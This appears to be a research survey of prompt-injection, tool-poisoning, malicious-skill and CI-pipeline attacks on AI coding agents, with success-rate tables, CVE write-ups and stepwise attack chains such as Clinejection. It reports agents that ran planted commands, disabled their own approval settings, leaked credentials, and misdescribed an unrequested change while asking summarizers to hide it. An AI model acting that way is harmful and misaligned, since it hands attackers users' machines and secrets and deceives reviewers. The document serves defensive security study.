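Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats the researchers' claim that the payload is invisible to code review and automated scanners. The claim is true, but the script that fetched the payload was in the repository, and a careful reviewer could have seen that the script ran whatever an outside server returned. That is a good reason to stop, even without knowing what the server would send.

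It is debatable whether this attack counts as prompt injection. The setup notes didn't contradict the developer's request, and a developer who followed them by hand would have lost control of the computer in the same way. The agent mainly removed the chance for an experienced developer to pause and become suspicious. Training a model to ignore instructions that don't come from the user wouldn't help much, since the task was to follow the project's instructions.

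Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show everything a setup command will run, including the contents of its scripts and anything those scripts fetch. That would be an improvement, but a server can return something different when the command runs, so the harness would have to save the version it displayed and run that one.

The demonstration is a single case without a success rate, but other evidence suggests that attacks succeed more often when the requested action looks ordinary. *CARI* (2026) tested several attacks on Codex and Claude Code. Attempts to make the agent install an untrusted software package succeeded in 93% to 100% of trials, while attempts to make it change file permissions or add a fake login key never succeeded. The failed attacks also contained more openly sensitive wording, so it is unclear from these results whether the products detected a dangerous action or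 only suspicious words.

### How often agents obeyed in 2025

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built LLMSmith, ran a much larger test of commands planted in rule files in *Your AI, My Shell*. They built 314 payloads from a public set of tests that security staff use to imitate attackers. The payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods real attackers use. Some only listed the computer's settings, while others searched for passwords or created user accounts. The researchers removed openly hostile words such as "steal" and told the agent to do the planted task first.

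For each test, a program opened a project in the editor, prompted the agent to reorganize the code according to the rule file, and recorded the commands the agent ran during the next three minutes. The researchers turned off all approval requests, which they say developers often do to save time. They ran each test once. The table gives the results for a TypeScript project.

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
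|---|---|
| Cursor, model chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The paper gives an attack success rate of 76.8% for Cursor with Gemini in one place, but its breakdown of all outcomes is consistent with 73.9%. It also reports tests of Cursor's automatic mode on four other projects, with attack success rates ranging from 66.9% to 84.1% across all five projects.

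A program compared the agent's commands with the expected one to determine whether each attack had succeeded. It accepted equivalent commands and discounted routine ones, such as changing folders. It counted an attack as successful if at least a fifth of the expected command's parts matched, or if any part beyond routine setup did. This standard is generous, so two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. They found the program 99.1% accurate, but only 89.6% of the successful attacks had fully carried out the intended action. If that share held in every configuration, Cursor's automatic mode fully completed about 75% of the attacks rather than 83%.

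The headline figure also gives the same weight to listing a computer's settings as to overwriting its login keys. In Cursor's automatic mode, attacks that gathered information about the computer succeeded 91% of the time. Attacks that sent data out succeeded 56% of the time, but that figure comes from only nine payloads.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), which covers the same research, calls the problem "a fundamental architectural flaw". Every editor in the study was vulnerable, which supports this view. But Gemini carried out 74% of the attacks in Cursor and 41% in GitHub Copilot, so the software around a model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed, even if it doesn't remove the flaw.

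### Newer models and products

Those results are for models and editors from mid-2025. The closest recent comparison is *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which tested newer products on repositories with a poisoned configuration or test file. The percentages below are for the study's standard wording of each request. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent.

| Product and model | Preparing the project (poisoned configuration file) | Running its tests (poisoned test file) |
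|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

Most of these rates are well below those from 2025, but the two studies used different payloads and put them in different files, so the gap doesn't measure progress. Nearly half of the test-file attacks on Codex with GPT-5.5 still succeeded, and Codex raised an alert in only 2.5% of those trials.

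The developer's wording also had some effect. The success rate against GPT-5.5 was 12.5% when the request to prepare the project was short and indirect, and 32.5% when it was vague and full of typing errors. Liu and colleagues had found little difference between five ways of starting the agent: 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded with each, though this was a small test in one editor.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 injections that people had placed on GitHub against five current models, including Claude Opus 5.5. Four never carried out an injected instruction, while the fifth, a small, fast model, did so in about one case in five. Most of the successful attacks targeted agents that sort incoming issues, which often run unattended.

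This is encouraging, but the test used mock tools and recorded only one response per attack. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned none in 16. An agent that stops when it meets an injection is safe but doesn't finish its task, so anyone who can post an issue might be able to interrupt its work. The injections found on GitHub may also be cruder than those written by an attacker who tests each attempt against a particular product.

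### What the model and the harness contribute

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested several models inside the same agents and later added releases from 2026, so their results can be used to compare the two influences. In their attack, the developer has connected a malicious outside tool through MCP and asks the agent to write a maze game. The tool's description leads the model to call the tool first, and the tool's reply contains an instruction to run a command that downloads and executes a script. The researchers tailored the text to each agent after extracting parts of its hidden instructions.

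On the older releases, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts for most combinations of agent and model. Results vary far more for newer releases and models. Each percentage is based on at most ten attempts, and a dash means the study has no result for that combination.

| Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
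| Windsurf | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Trae | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Cursor | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code | – | – | 0% | 0% |

There were too few attempts for the difference between 10% and 20% to mean much, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 100%. In Cline, that larger difference came entirely from changing the model.

The results also depended on the harness. The attack succeeded every time on an older release of Cursor running Claude Sonnet 4, but in only 10% of attempts on a newer release with the same model. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to a redesign in which Cursor and Claude Code at first give the model only the names of outside tools. The malicious description therefore doesn't reach the model and can't lead it to call the tool.

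The attack failed every time on Cline and Windsurf with the two newer Claude models, although neither agent has this redesign. The researchers call the redesign the decisive defense and say that agents without it remain exposed whichever model they use, but their results don't support the second claim. Either a resistant model or a better harness seems to have been enough to stop this particular attack. An attacker who adapted to the redesign might do better.

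Other studies find that attack success depends heavily on the harness. In *Beyond the Payload*, the test-file attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode. *CARI* compared commercial products with mini-swe-agent, a very simple research harness. The success rate for GPT-5.4-mini was 84.7% in the simple harness and 61.3% in Codex. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 98.0% in the simple harness and 58.7% in Claude Code.

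A harness can also contain flaws that help the attacker. Lee and colleagues intercepted messages between agents and models, and took apart some of the software to see how it handled tool calls. They found 15 security issues, six of them in the code that checks a command before running it. By combining such issues, they could run any command through five of the eight agents and steal files from anywhere on the computer through four, all without the user's approval.

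In one of these attacks, instructions on a web page made the agent edit a settings file to turn off approval requests and then run a command. In another, the instruction was in a file name inside an included library, and it reached the model as soon as the developer made any request. The harness relied on the model to determine whether a command needed approval, so a model following the injected instruction could exempt its own command from review.

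Two of the 15 issues received CVE numbers. Vendors dismissed some other reports as intended behavior, largely because the user starts the attack by opening a project or asking for a web page. The researchers have the better argument, because a developer who asks an agent to read a page hasn't agreed to run commands written by the page's author.

### Where the attacker puts the instruction

Two studies reached opposite results on almost the same version of Claude Code. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven products in November 2025 by hiding instructions in the description of an outside tool. One of its four attacks told the product to download and run a remote script. Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Continue and Gemini CLI refused. Cursor and Cline ran the script, and Langflow tried to download it but couldn't run shell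 scripts.

Claude Code was using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that test. With the same model and a slightly later version of Claude Code, Xie and colleagues succeeded in 70% of attempts, probably because they put the decisive instruction in the tool's reply. When they put everything in the description, as Huang and colleagues did, their success rate on Claude Code was also zero. Xie and colleagues argue that a reply has more influence because it comes at the end of the model's input, just before the model chooses its next action.

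The comparison of seven products is less useful as a ranking because Huang and colleagues graded each result as safe, partial or unsafe instead of measuring a success rate, and the products didn't all use the same model. They also write that Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", so the test may partly have measured whether the products obey their user. They still conclude that Cline is one of the two most secure products, which would be poor guidance for someone mainly worried about code execution.

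The text an attacker puts around a command can matter more than the command's position in a file. Liu and colleagues varied the text around 20 payloads in Cursor. Fifteen payloads succeeded with the original text, and 19 when the researchers moved it elsewhere in the rule file. At most one succeeded when they removed the part that made the command seem compulsory. A low success rate in a study may therefore mean only that the study used unconvincing wording.

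### Attempts and completed actions

The studies also define success differently. Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent called its command tool with the intended command, whatever happened afterwards. Liu and colleagues counted commands that ran, though some achieved only part of what the attacker intended. The tools in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* were imitations, so they couldn't perform real actions. Lee and colleagues showed that complete attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they would work.

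The harness or a sandbox may still stop a command that the model requests, so an attack success rate based on requests mostly measures how easily an attacker can steer the model. A company choosing a coding agent needs the rate of completed actions under its own settings, which could be much lower than the 83% recorded for Cursor with every approval turned off.

Counting only terminal commands can also miss attacks. Liu and colleagues changed their instructions so that Cursor would write the planted commands into a project source file. In 277 of 314 tests, the file contained signs of the malicious commands. Even if a developer had blocked the agent from using the terminal, such commands could run the next time the developer started the program.

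## Files and extensions that run later

Commands planted in a program's source code can't run until a developer starts the program. Other files in the same project can take effect sooner, because editors, version control software and agents read them automatically. An agent that can write these files may be able to run code without requesting terminal access.

Developer tools often keep their settings in the project folder so that everyone who works on the project shares them. Four kinds of file are especially useful to an attacker:

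- Editor settings can control which of the agent's actions need approval.
- A task file lists commands for the editor, and it can make the editor run one as soon as someone opens the folder.
- A Git hook is a small script that Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, runs automatically during certain operations.
- An MCP configuration file lists the outside tools that the agent should connect to. For a tool on the same computer, the entry includes the command that starts it.

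A harness can't forbid the agent to write files. The slides for *BadVibes* (2026), a Black Hat conference talk, say that an agent must be able to modify its project to function. In mid-2025, both GitHub Copilot and Cursor let their agents create files in the project without approval, although they normally asked before running a command. An attacker could exploit that difference by making the agent write a command into a file that another program would later run.

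### Four vulnerabilities in coding editors

Researchers found this weakness in three products between 2025 and 2026:

| Vulnerability | File the agent could write | What happened next | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | The project's editor settings | Copilot stopped asking for approval and ran a command | August 2025 update |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | A new MCP configuration file | Cursor started the "tool" named in the file | Version 1.3.9 |
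| Cursor, CVE-2026-26268 | Git settings or hooks | Git ran the attacker's script outside the sandbox | Version 2.5 |
| Amazon's Kiro, CVE-2026-10591 | A task file | Kiro ran the task when someone opened the folder | Version 0.11 |

*GitHub Copilot*, a report on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes the Copilot attack in Microsoft's editor VS Code. Copilot saved its changes to disk immediately instead of showing them for review. An experimental VS Code setting turned off all of Copilot's approval requests, and a project's settings file could enable it. Text planted in a source file made Copilot enable that setting and then run a terminal command. The command only opened the calculator, which is a common and harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code. The same text could have come from a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool's output.

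The researcher also made the attack work with invisible characters, but less reliably. Models often refuse such instructions, and VS Code usually marks the characters. Microsoft received the report on June 29, 2025, and replied a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022, a separate Microsoft editor, as vulnerable before version 17.14.12, so the flaw wasn't limited to VS Code.

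INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) explains that Cursor asked before editing an existing "dotfile" (a file, usually for settings, whose name starts with a dot) but didn't ask before creating a new one. If a project had no MCP configuration file, an injected agent could create one that listed the attacker's command as a new tool. SC Media's *Cursor flaw risks RCE from prompt injections on MCP server, researchers say* reports that Aim Labs, which found the flaw, delivered the injection through data from an outside service such as Slack. An attacker might therefore only need to post a message that the agent would later read.

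Cursor correctly noted in its advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, that an attacker would have to combine the flaw with a separate prompt injection. That requirement is not very reassuring, because Cursor's agent followed most of the planted commands in the 2025 tests described in the previous section.

According to the AWS bulletin *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), crafted instructions could make the file-writing tool in Kiro, Amazon's coding editor, create a task file that ran when the folder was opened. AWS offered no workaround, so users had to upgrade. Embrace The Red had already told Microsoft in 2025 that task files were another way to attack Copilot.

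The pattern extends well beyond these four files. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways past the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote something that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or treated as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* cites the example of an editor's Python extension, which looks for the interpreter it should use. The article adds that Google downgraded the two findings about its products, so vendors don't all consider such escapes equally serious.

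### When a malicious repository is enough

The Copilot, Kiro and Cursor MCP attacks all need prompt injection, because the agent has to write the harmful file. It is less clear whether the Git attack needs it, because there are two different accounts of that case.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes a prompt-injected agent that writes to Git's settings or hooks from inside Cursor's sandbox. Git then runs the planted code outside the sandbox, with no action by the user. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* reports the version found by the security company Novee, in which the project already contains the hook when the developer downloads it. The attacker hides the hook in a second repository nested inside the project's main one. The agent, guided by a rules file in the project, triggers the hook by performing a routine Git operation.

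In Novee's version, the agent doesn't have to write anything harmful, but the attacker's text still influences what it does. Hackread's statement that cloning (downloading) the project is enough seems too strong, because the agent must also use Git. The article also calls the script a "pre-commit" hook but describes a checkout, which doesn't normally trigger that kind of hook. In both accounts, Git ends up running the attacker's script.

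Other flaws in Cursor required no prompt injection at all:

- A developer could approve a harmless MCP tool in a shared project, and an attacker with access to the project could later replace it with a malicious command. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) records that Cursor didn't ask for approval again.
- Cursor for Windows ran a fake copy of Git if the project contained one in its main folder. It did this at startup and repeatedly afterwards, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026).
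- One way of starting Cursor's agent created a fresh copy of the project and passed the contents of a setup file directly to a shell. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* says this step ran without the sandbox even if the developer had asked for it.

A malicious project can arrive by means other than cloning. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* describes an attack through Git's settings that affected several agents. The attacker's Git folder had to come with the project's files, so an ordinary clone couldn't trigger the attack. Some of the agents were still vulnerable when the security company Manifold published its findings.

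These cases call for different precautions. If the editor runs a planted program without involving the model, a better-trained model doesn't help, but a developer can avoid the danger by not opening strangers' projects. In the Slack attack on Cursor, the project could be the developer's own and contain nothing malicious before the attack. A model that resists injection would help there, as would a harness that refuses to create the configuration file.

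### An instruction file written by a library

A file can also redirect an agent without containing any commands for a computer to run. AGENTS.md is a common name for a rule file, the same kind of file that carried the planted commands in the Cursor tests. Codex treats it as trusted, so anyone who can change it can influence the agent's later work.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a software library made this change. The company's security testers wrote a small program that printed a greeting and used a library they had made malicious. The attack worked as follows:

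1. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI".
2. Codex began the task in a new, isolated environment without internet access. The build step there ran the malicious library.
3. The library checked whether it was running under Codex. If so, it wrote a new AGENTS.md.
4. Codex read the file and followed it.

The file contained instructions for Codex to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute delay to the program, and describe the change as if it had done what the developer asked. Codex also inserted a comment asking any AI system that summarized the work not to mention the delay. A colleague who read only the summary could have approved a change the developer hadn't requested.

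According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised library. NVIDIA accepts OpenAI's premise, since the attacker's code was already running before Codex read the file. That code could also have edited the program directly.

But the agent does give the attacker another way to affect the real project. The library ran in a temporary environment with no internet connection, while Codex's work was meant to leave that environment as a proposed change to the project. If a colleague accepted the change, which its misleading description makes more likely, the delay would remain even after the team removed the library. This is a modest gain for an attacker who already has a malicious library in place, and NVIDIA's single demonstration doesn't show how often Codex would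 accept a more obviously harmful instruction.

### How a tool's description reaches the model

A developer who connects an outside tool also adds text to the model's input. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as an MCP "client" and the tool as running on a "server", which can be a program on the same computer or a remote service. When the two connect, the harness receives a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. The harness puts the whole list into the model's input, and calls to the server then go through the same loop as any other tool call.

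A tool's author writes its description, and the model reads it before calling any tool. Hiding hostile instructions in a tool's description or reply is known as tool poisoning. The malicious tool may never have to run. Zhou and colleagues cite the MCP-ITP attack, in which one tool's description leads the agent to misuse a different, harmless tool, so a log of calls to the malicious tool would be empty.

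A poisoned description can lose its influence during a long task, however. Zhou and colleagues studied descriptions that tell the agent to use a malicious tool when a certain condition occurs. They call an attack $\epsilon$-persistent over $T$ rounds if, for every round $t$ from 1 to $T$,

$$\phi(C_t) = 1 \implies P(a_t = T_m \mid C_t) \ge \epsilon$$

Here $C_t$ is everything in the model's input at round $t$, and $\phi(C_t) = 1$ means the condition is present. The right side is the probability that the agent's action $a_t$ is a call to the malicious tool $T_m$. An attack's persistence is its success rate in its worst round, so an attack that works nine times out of ten early on but never in round 15 has a persistence of zero. This strict standard suits an attacker who can't predict when the condition will occur.

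The researchers tested a simple attack on a 20-round task. The agent had a harmless search tool and a malicious tool described as a translator. Its description included an instruction to use it whenever the agent found a particular piece of corrupted text. The researchers placed that text in the result of an earlier tool call so that it would take effect in one chosen round, from the second to the twentieth. They ran each version 20 times.

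The attack failed immediately on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B called the malicious tool in some early rounds, but the attack's success rate soon fell close to zero. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models had stopped mentioning the corrupted text in their reasoning. When they began the smaller model's reasoning with "Given the corrupted text", the attack's persistence rose from 0 to about 0.9.

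An attacker can't normally write the start of a model's reasoning, so this was a test of the explanation rather than a practical attack. SEAL instead uses a string of characters that leads the model to produce such an opening itself. It first searches for a separate string for each of many simulated situations, then combines these into a single string that works across all of them. The attacker runs the search in advance on a substitute model, because they are assumed to have no access to the victim's.

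Zhou and colleagues report that SEAL was effective in seven multi-round scenarios and carried over to other models. This is a good reason not to rely on long tasks to weaken an attack. But the Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024, and the success rates in the simple test measure only how often a model chose a malicious tool.

### Instructions hidden in a skill

Agents can also install "skills", which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of work, such as making presentations. A skill contains a main file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts or templates. At first, the harness gives the model only the skill's name, location and short description. If the skill seems relevant, the agent opens the full instructions and may run the scripts.

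Public marketplaces distribute skills written by strangers. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that many defenses against prompt injection don't suit skills. A harness can tell a model to ignore any instructions in an invoice, because an invoice should contain only data, but a skill is made of instructions the user wants the agent to follow, so the model has to work out which of them are harmful.

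The researchers tested this with 23 skills and 202 combinations of a planted instruction and an ordinary task. In 76 combinations, the instruction was one an agent should never follow, such as encrypting the user's files, sending away the password and deleting the originals. The other 126 used instructions that could be reasonable in some workplaces. For example, one instruction in a presentation skill was to back up every edited file to an outside server.

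To remove the ambiguity, the researchers added a company policy to the agent's system prompt. One version approved the backup, so the agent was supposed to make it. Another prohibited transfers to unapproved destinations, so making the backup counted as a security failure. An agent that refused everything would avoid the attacks but fail at legitimate work.

Attacks succeeded in up to 80% of cases on the leading models in the study. For the openly harmful instructions, the researchers also varied the skill, the user's task and the position of the planted line over five runs. With most models, more than half of these instructions succeeded at least once. This second measure applies to an attacker who can distribute several versions of a skill, and it gives a higher figure than the success rate of a single attempt. The paper reports 126 ambiguous combinations in one place and 139 in another,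 but this hardly affects the overall result.

### Harmful code shipped with a skill

A skill's author can put the attack in a script instead of a suspicious sentence, so the model only has to run the script while using the skill for its advertised purpose. In *PhantomSkill*, Lin and Yu (2026) compared the two approaches on GPT-5.5. They also tested scripts whose harmful behavior looked like an ordinary security mistake. These scripts worked normally until input from the attacker triggered the flaw.

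| Form of the attack | Attack succeeded | Agent warned, refused or asked for confirmation | Skill still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in SKILL.md | 0.0% | 42.1% | 100.0% |
| Openly malicious script | 46.3% | 25.4% | 73.3% |
| Obscured malicious script | 57.0% | 13.2% | 73.3% |
| Script disguised as a security mistake | 58.8% | 11.4% | 96.6% |

The largest difference was between written instructions, which never succeeded, and scripts, which succeeded in nearly half the trials even when they were openly malicious. The disguise raised the success rate by less than two percentage points over a script that was only obscured. Its clearer advantage was that the skill kept working, so the user had less reason to suspect anything.

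Lin and Yu's result of zero for written instructions may be compatible with the findings of Schmotz and colleagues, because the studies used different models and different instructions. Lin and Yu describe theirs as straightforward malicious instructions, whereas many in the earlier study resembled routine office procedures. GPT-5.5 may well resist the first kind but still follow some of the second.

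The success of the script attacks also varied greatly by model. In Cursor, disguised scripts succeeded in 95.6% of trials with GLM-4.7, 58.8% with GPT-5.5, 32.2% with Qwen3 and 3.3% with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus detected the disguised scripts in 90% of trials. Qwen3 detected none, so detection can't explain why attacks on it had a fairly low success rate. An attack also fails if the agent never runs the script.

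Security scanners varied just as widely. Snyk's scanner identified 98.9% of the disguised scripts as malware. A Cisco scanner that uses GPT-4o identified 76.3% of them, compared with 100% of the openly malicious scripts. Mondoo's scanner identified none of either kind. The Cisco scanner flagged nearly all the disguised scripts as ordinary vulnerabilities. Lin and Yu argue that reviewers shouldn't treat these as minor, because the agent may give the script private files and passwords. A marketplace that rejects only confirmed malware could therefore publish a dangerous skill even though its scanner had flagged it.

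A harmful script in a skill is closer to conventional malware than to prompt injection. Training a model to ignore hostile instructions won't make the script safe, although a model that reads the script first may refuse to run it. A sandbox can limit what the script can do whether or not the model recognizes the danger. Hidden instructions need a different check, because a scanner that looks only for malicious code may miss an instruction written as an ordinary sentence about backups.

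The same applies to MCP. A tool's description can steer the model, but a tool that runs on the developer's computer is also a program. It can do harm as soon as the harness starts it, even if its description is accurate and the model never calls it.

### Files an agent shouldn't be able to change

The Copilot case shows why an agent should not be able to write the files that define its own permissions. An approval request offers little protection if the agent can turn it off. Even if the model is usually trustworthy, one successful injection is enough to remove the approval check on everything that follows.

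Embrace The Red would go further and require a person to approve every file change. That would have stopped the Copilot attack if the developer had read and understood the change. But a coding agent may edit dozens of files during one task, and most of those edits don't affect its permissions. A harness can let the agent edit ordinary source code while protecting a smaller group of sensitive files.

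That protection has to cover the creation of new files as well as changes to existing ones. Cursor's MCP flaw arose because the harness checked only the changes. Approval should apply to the exact contents of a configuration file and expire when they change, because an approved tool can be replaced later, as happened in a case above. Developers often use several agents in one project, as Embrace The Red notes, so each agent needs to be kept away from the others' settings as well as its own.

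If an agent has a shell, it can run a command to write a file that its file-writing tool is blocked from writing. In NVIDIA's test, a library wrote AGENTS.md, so restricting Codex's own editing tool would not have prevented the write. The operating system has to enforce the restriction on every process the agent starts.

Task files, Git hooks and MCP entries should have the same protection even when they don't set permissions, because other programs run commands from them. Any list of such files will probably be incomplete, given how many Cohen and colleagues found in products that already had sandboxes. The agent also has to edit some files that run, such as tests and build scripts, as part of its work. It is safer to run those inside the sandbox than in the developer's ordinary terminal.

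Instruction files are awkward to restrict because developers may reasonably want an agent to update them. A harness could allow updates but use only the version that a person has reviewed and saved in the project's history. With that rule, Codex would have ignored the AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's test, which Git wasn't yet tracking, and changed the greeting.

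## Agents in automated build pipelines

Developers can watch a coding agent work on their laptops, but many software projects now also run agents in build pipelines, where often nobody is watching. A build pipeline is a series of automatic steps that turn source code into finished software, usually by testing the code, packaging it and publishing the package for people to install. Programmers call this CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery.

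GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running automated build pipelines. A project contains files called workflows, which list steps and the event that starts them, such as a change to the code or a scheduled time. When the event occurs, GitHub runs the steps on a temporary machine. Some projects have added agents to their workflows to answer bug reports or review changes that outsiders propose.

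An agent in a build pipeline is unusually exposed. On a public project, a stranger can open an issue that both starts the agent and puts text into its input, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to ask about the issue, as they would with a malicious invoice. The machine running the agent may also hold credentials, which GitHub calls secrets, including the key to the project's AI account and the tokens for publishing its software.

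### The weakness in Cline's pipeline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editor or use from the command line. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to every new issue. The workflow let any GitHub user start Claude, gave Claude a command shell, and copied the issue's title directly into the prompt.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, described how an attacker could get from an issue title to Cline's publishing credentials:

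1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the agent to install a certain package before continuing.
2. The agent installs it. The package contains a script that runs automatically during installation, so the model never gets a chance to inspect it.
3. The script replaces files in the project's cache, where workflows keep downloaded libraries so that they don't have to fetch them again.
4. That night, the workflow that publishes Cline's daily test version loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
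5. The code copies the tokens for publishing Cline to two extension marketplaces and to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

The agent could read the code and write to issues on GitHub, but it couldn't change the code. The cache gave an attacker a way around this limit, because all workflows on a project's main branch can access the same cache, even if they never use it. A workflow can't normally overwrite an existing cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when the cache exceeds its size limit. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, and then replace them. GitHub used to delete entries once a day, but in November 2025 it began deleting them immediately, which reduced the time needed for the attack to minutes.

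Cline's production release workflow didn't load anything from the cache, but the nightly one did, and its tokens gave the same publishing access. The two marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension. On npm a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases.

### What Khan demonstrated and what an attacker did

Khan tested the first two steps in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own AI account. Claude ran the planted package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made. He didn't poison Cline's real cache or take its tokens. He inferred that the later steps would work from his knowledge of GitHub's cache and his use of the same technique in other projects.

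He reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published his findings on February 9. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Someone else may already have been inside the pipeline. Khan found failed nightly runs from January 31 to February 3 with a distinctive trace left by a cache-poisoning tool he had published. On February 10, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to have working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Cline told Khan the next day that it had replaced all the credentials. But it had deleted the wrong npm token, and the npm page it used to check didn't list the exposed one.

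At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, an unknown party used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes were the version number and an added install script that put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token.

Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads during those hours. Automated systems also download packages, and one person may download a package several times, so this isn't the number of people affected. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The altered package didn't affect Cline's editor extensions, as The Hacker News (2026) also reported, so the damage was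 far smaller than it could have been for a product with an announced five million installs.

Whoever held the token could have installed almost anything, so the seriousness of the breach depends little on whether OpenClaw is, as Rizwan describes it, a legitimate project that poses no security risk.

It is still uncertain how the attacker got the token. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious route but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. Rizwan's account explains how the theft could have happened but doesn't identify the issue that caused it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Prompt injection is the most likely explanation, given the timing and the signs of cache poisoning, but the case doesn't prove that an injected issue led to a malicious release.

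### From one package to everyone who installs it

A publishing token lets its holder upload a new version from any computer, without touching the project's source code. Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced its exposure. But that approval was part of Cline's own workflow. The attacker in February bypassed the workflow, and the registry accepted the upload because the token was valid.

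After that, the project's users spread the attack by installing updates. An npm package can run a script with the user's permissions as soon as the user installs it. Editor extensions often update automatically, and Khan points out that these extensions may be able to reach a developer's login keys and source code. Another company's build pipeline may also install the package, which exposes that company's secrets.

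These later victims can be harmed even if they don't use an AI agent, and a better-trained model on their computers wouldn't help. They could protect themselves by pinning the version they install and delaying updates, but this would also delay genuine security fixes.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published similar attacks on three agents that run in GitHub Actions, two of which he tested with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. His report, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), is named after "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct hacked machines. In Guan's attacks, that channel was GitHub, where the attacker wrote instructions and the agent posted the stolen credentials, so the attacker needed no server.

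A pull request, which appears in the table below, is a proposed change to a project's code.

| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the credentials appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | A comment on the pull request | Blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation and paid $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title of an issue and its comments | A public comment on the issue | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 |
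| GitHub Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | A file in a new pull request | Called it a known limitation and paid $500 |

Anthropic rated the Claude flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That disclosure is useful, but the limitation is serious for a product meant to read code changes, which on a public project often come from strangers. Guan notes that blocking one command achieves little when others can return the same information, and recommends listing the few commands the agent may use.

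Unlike the other attacks, the Copilot attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent. The maintainer would have seen only a harmless request, because the instructions were in an HTML comment.

GitHub had also given Copilot three protections against credential theft, and all three failed. A filter removed secrets from the agent's shell, but other programs on the same machine still held them, and the shell could inspect those programs. A scanner searched the agent's changes for the usual patterns of GitHub tokens but missed the stolen credentials. A firewall restricted network access but had to allow GitHub, because the agent delivers its work there. All three protections left the secrets on the machine where the agent ran a stranger's commands.

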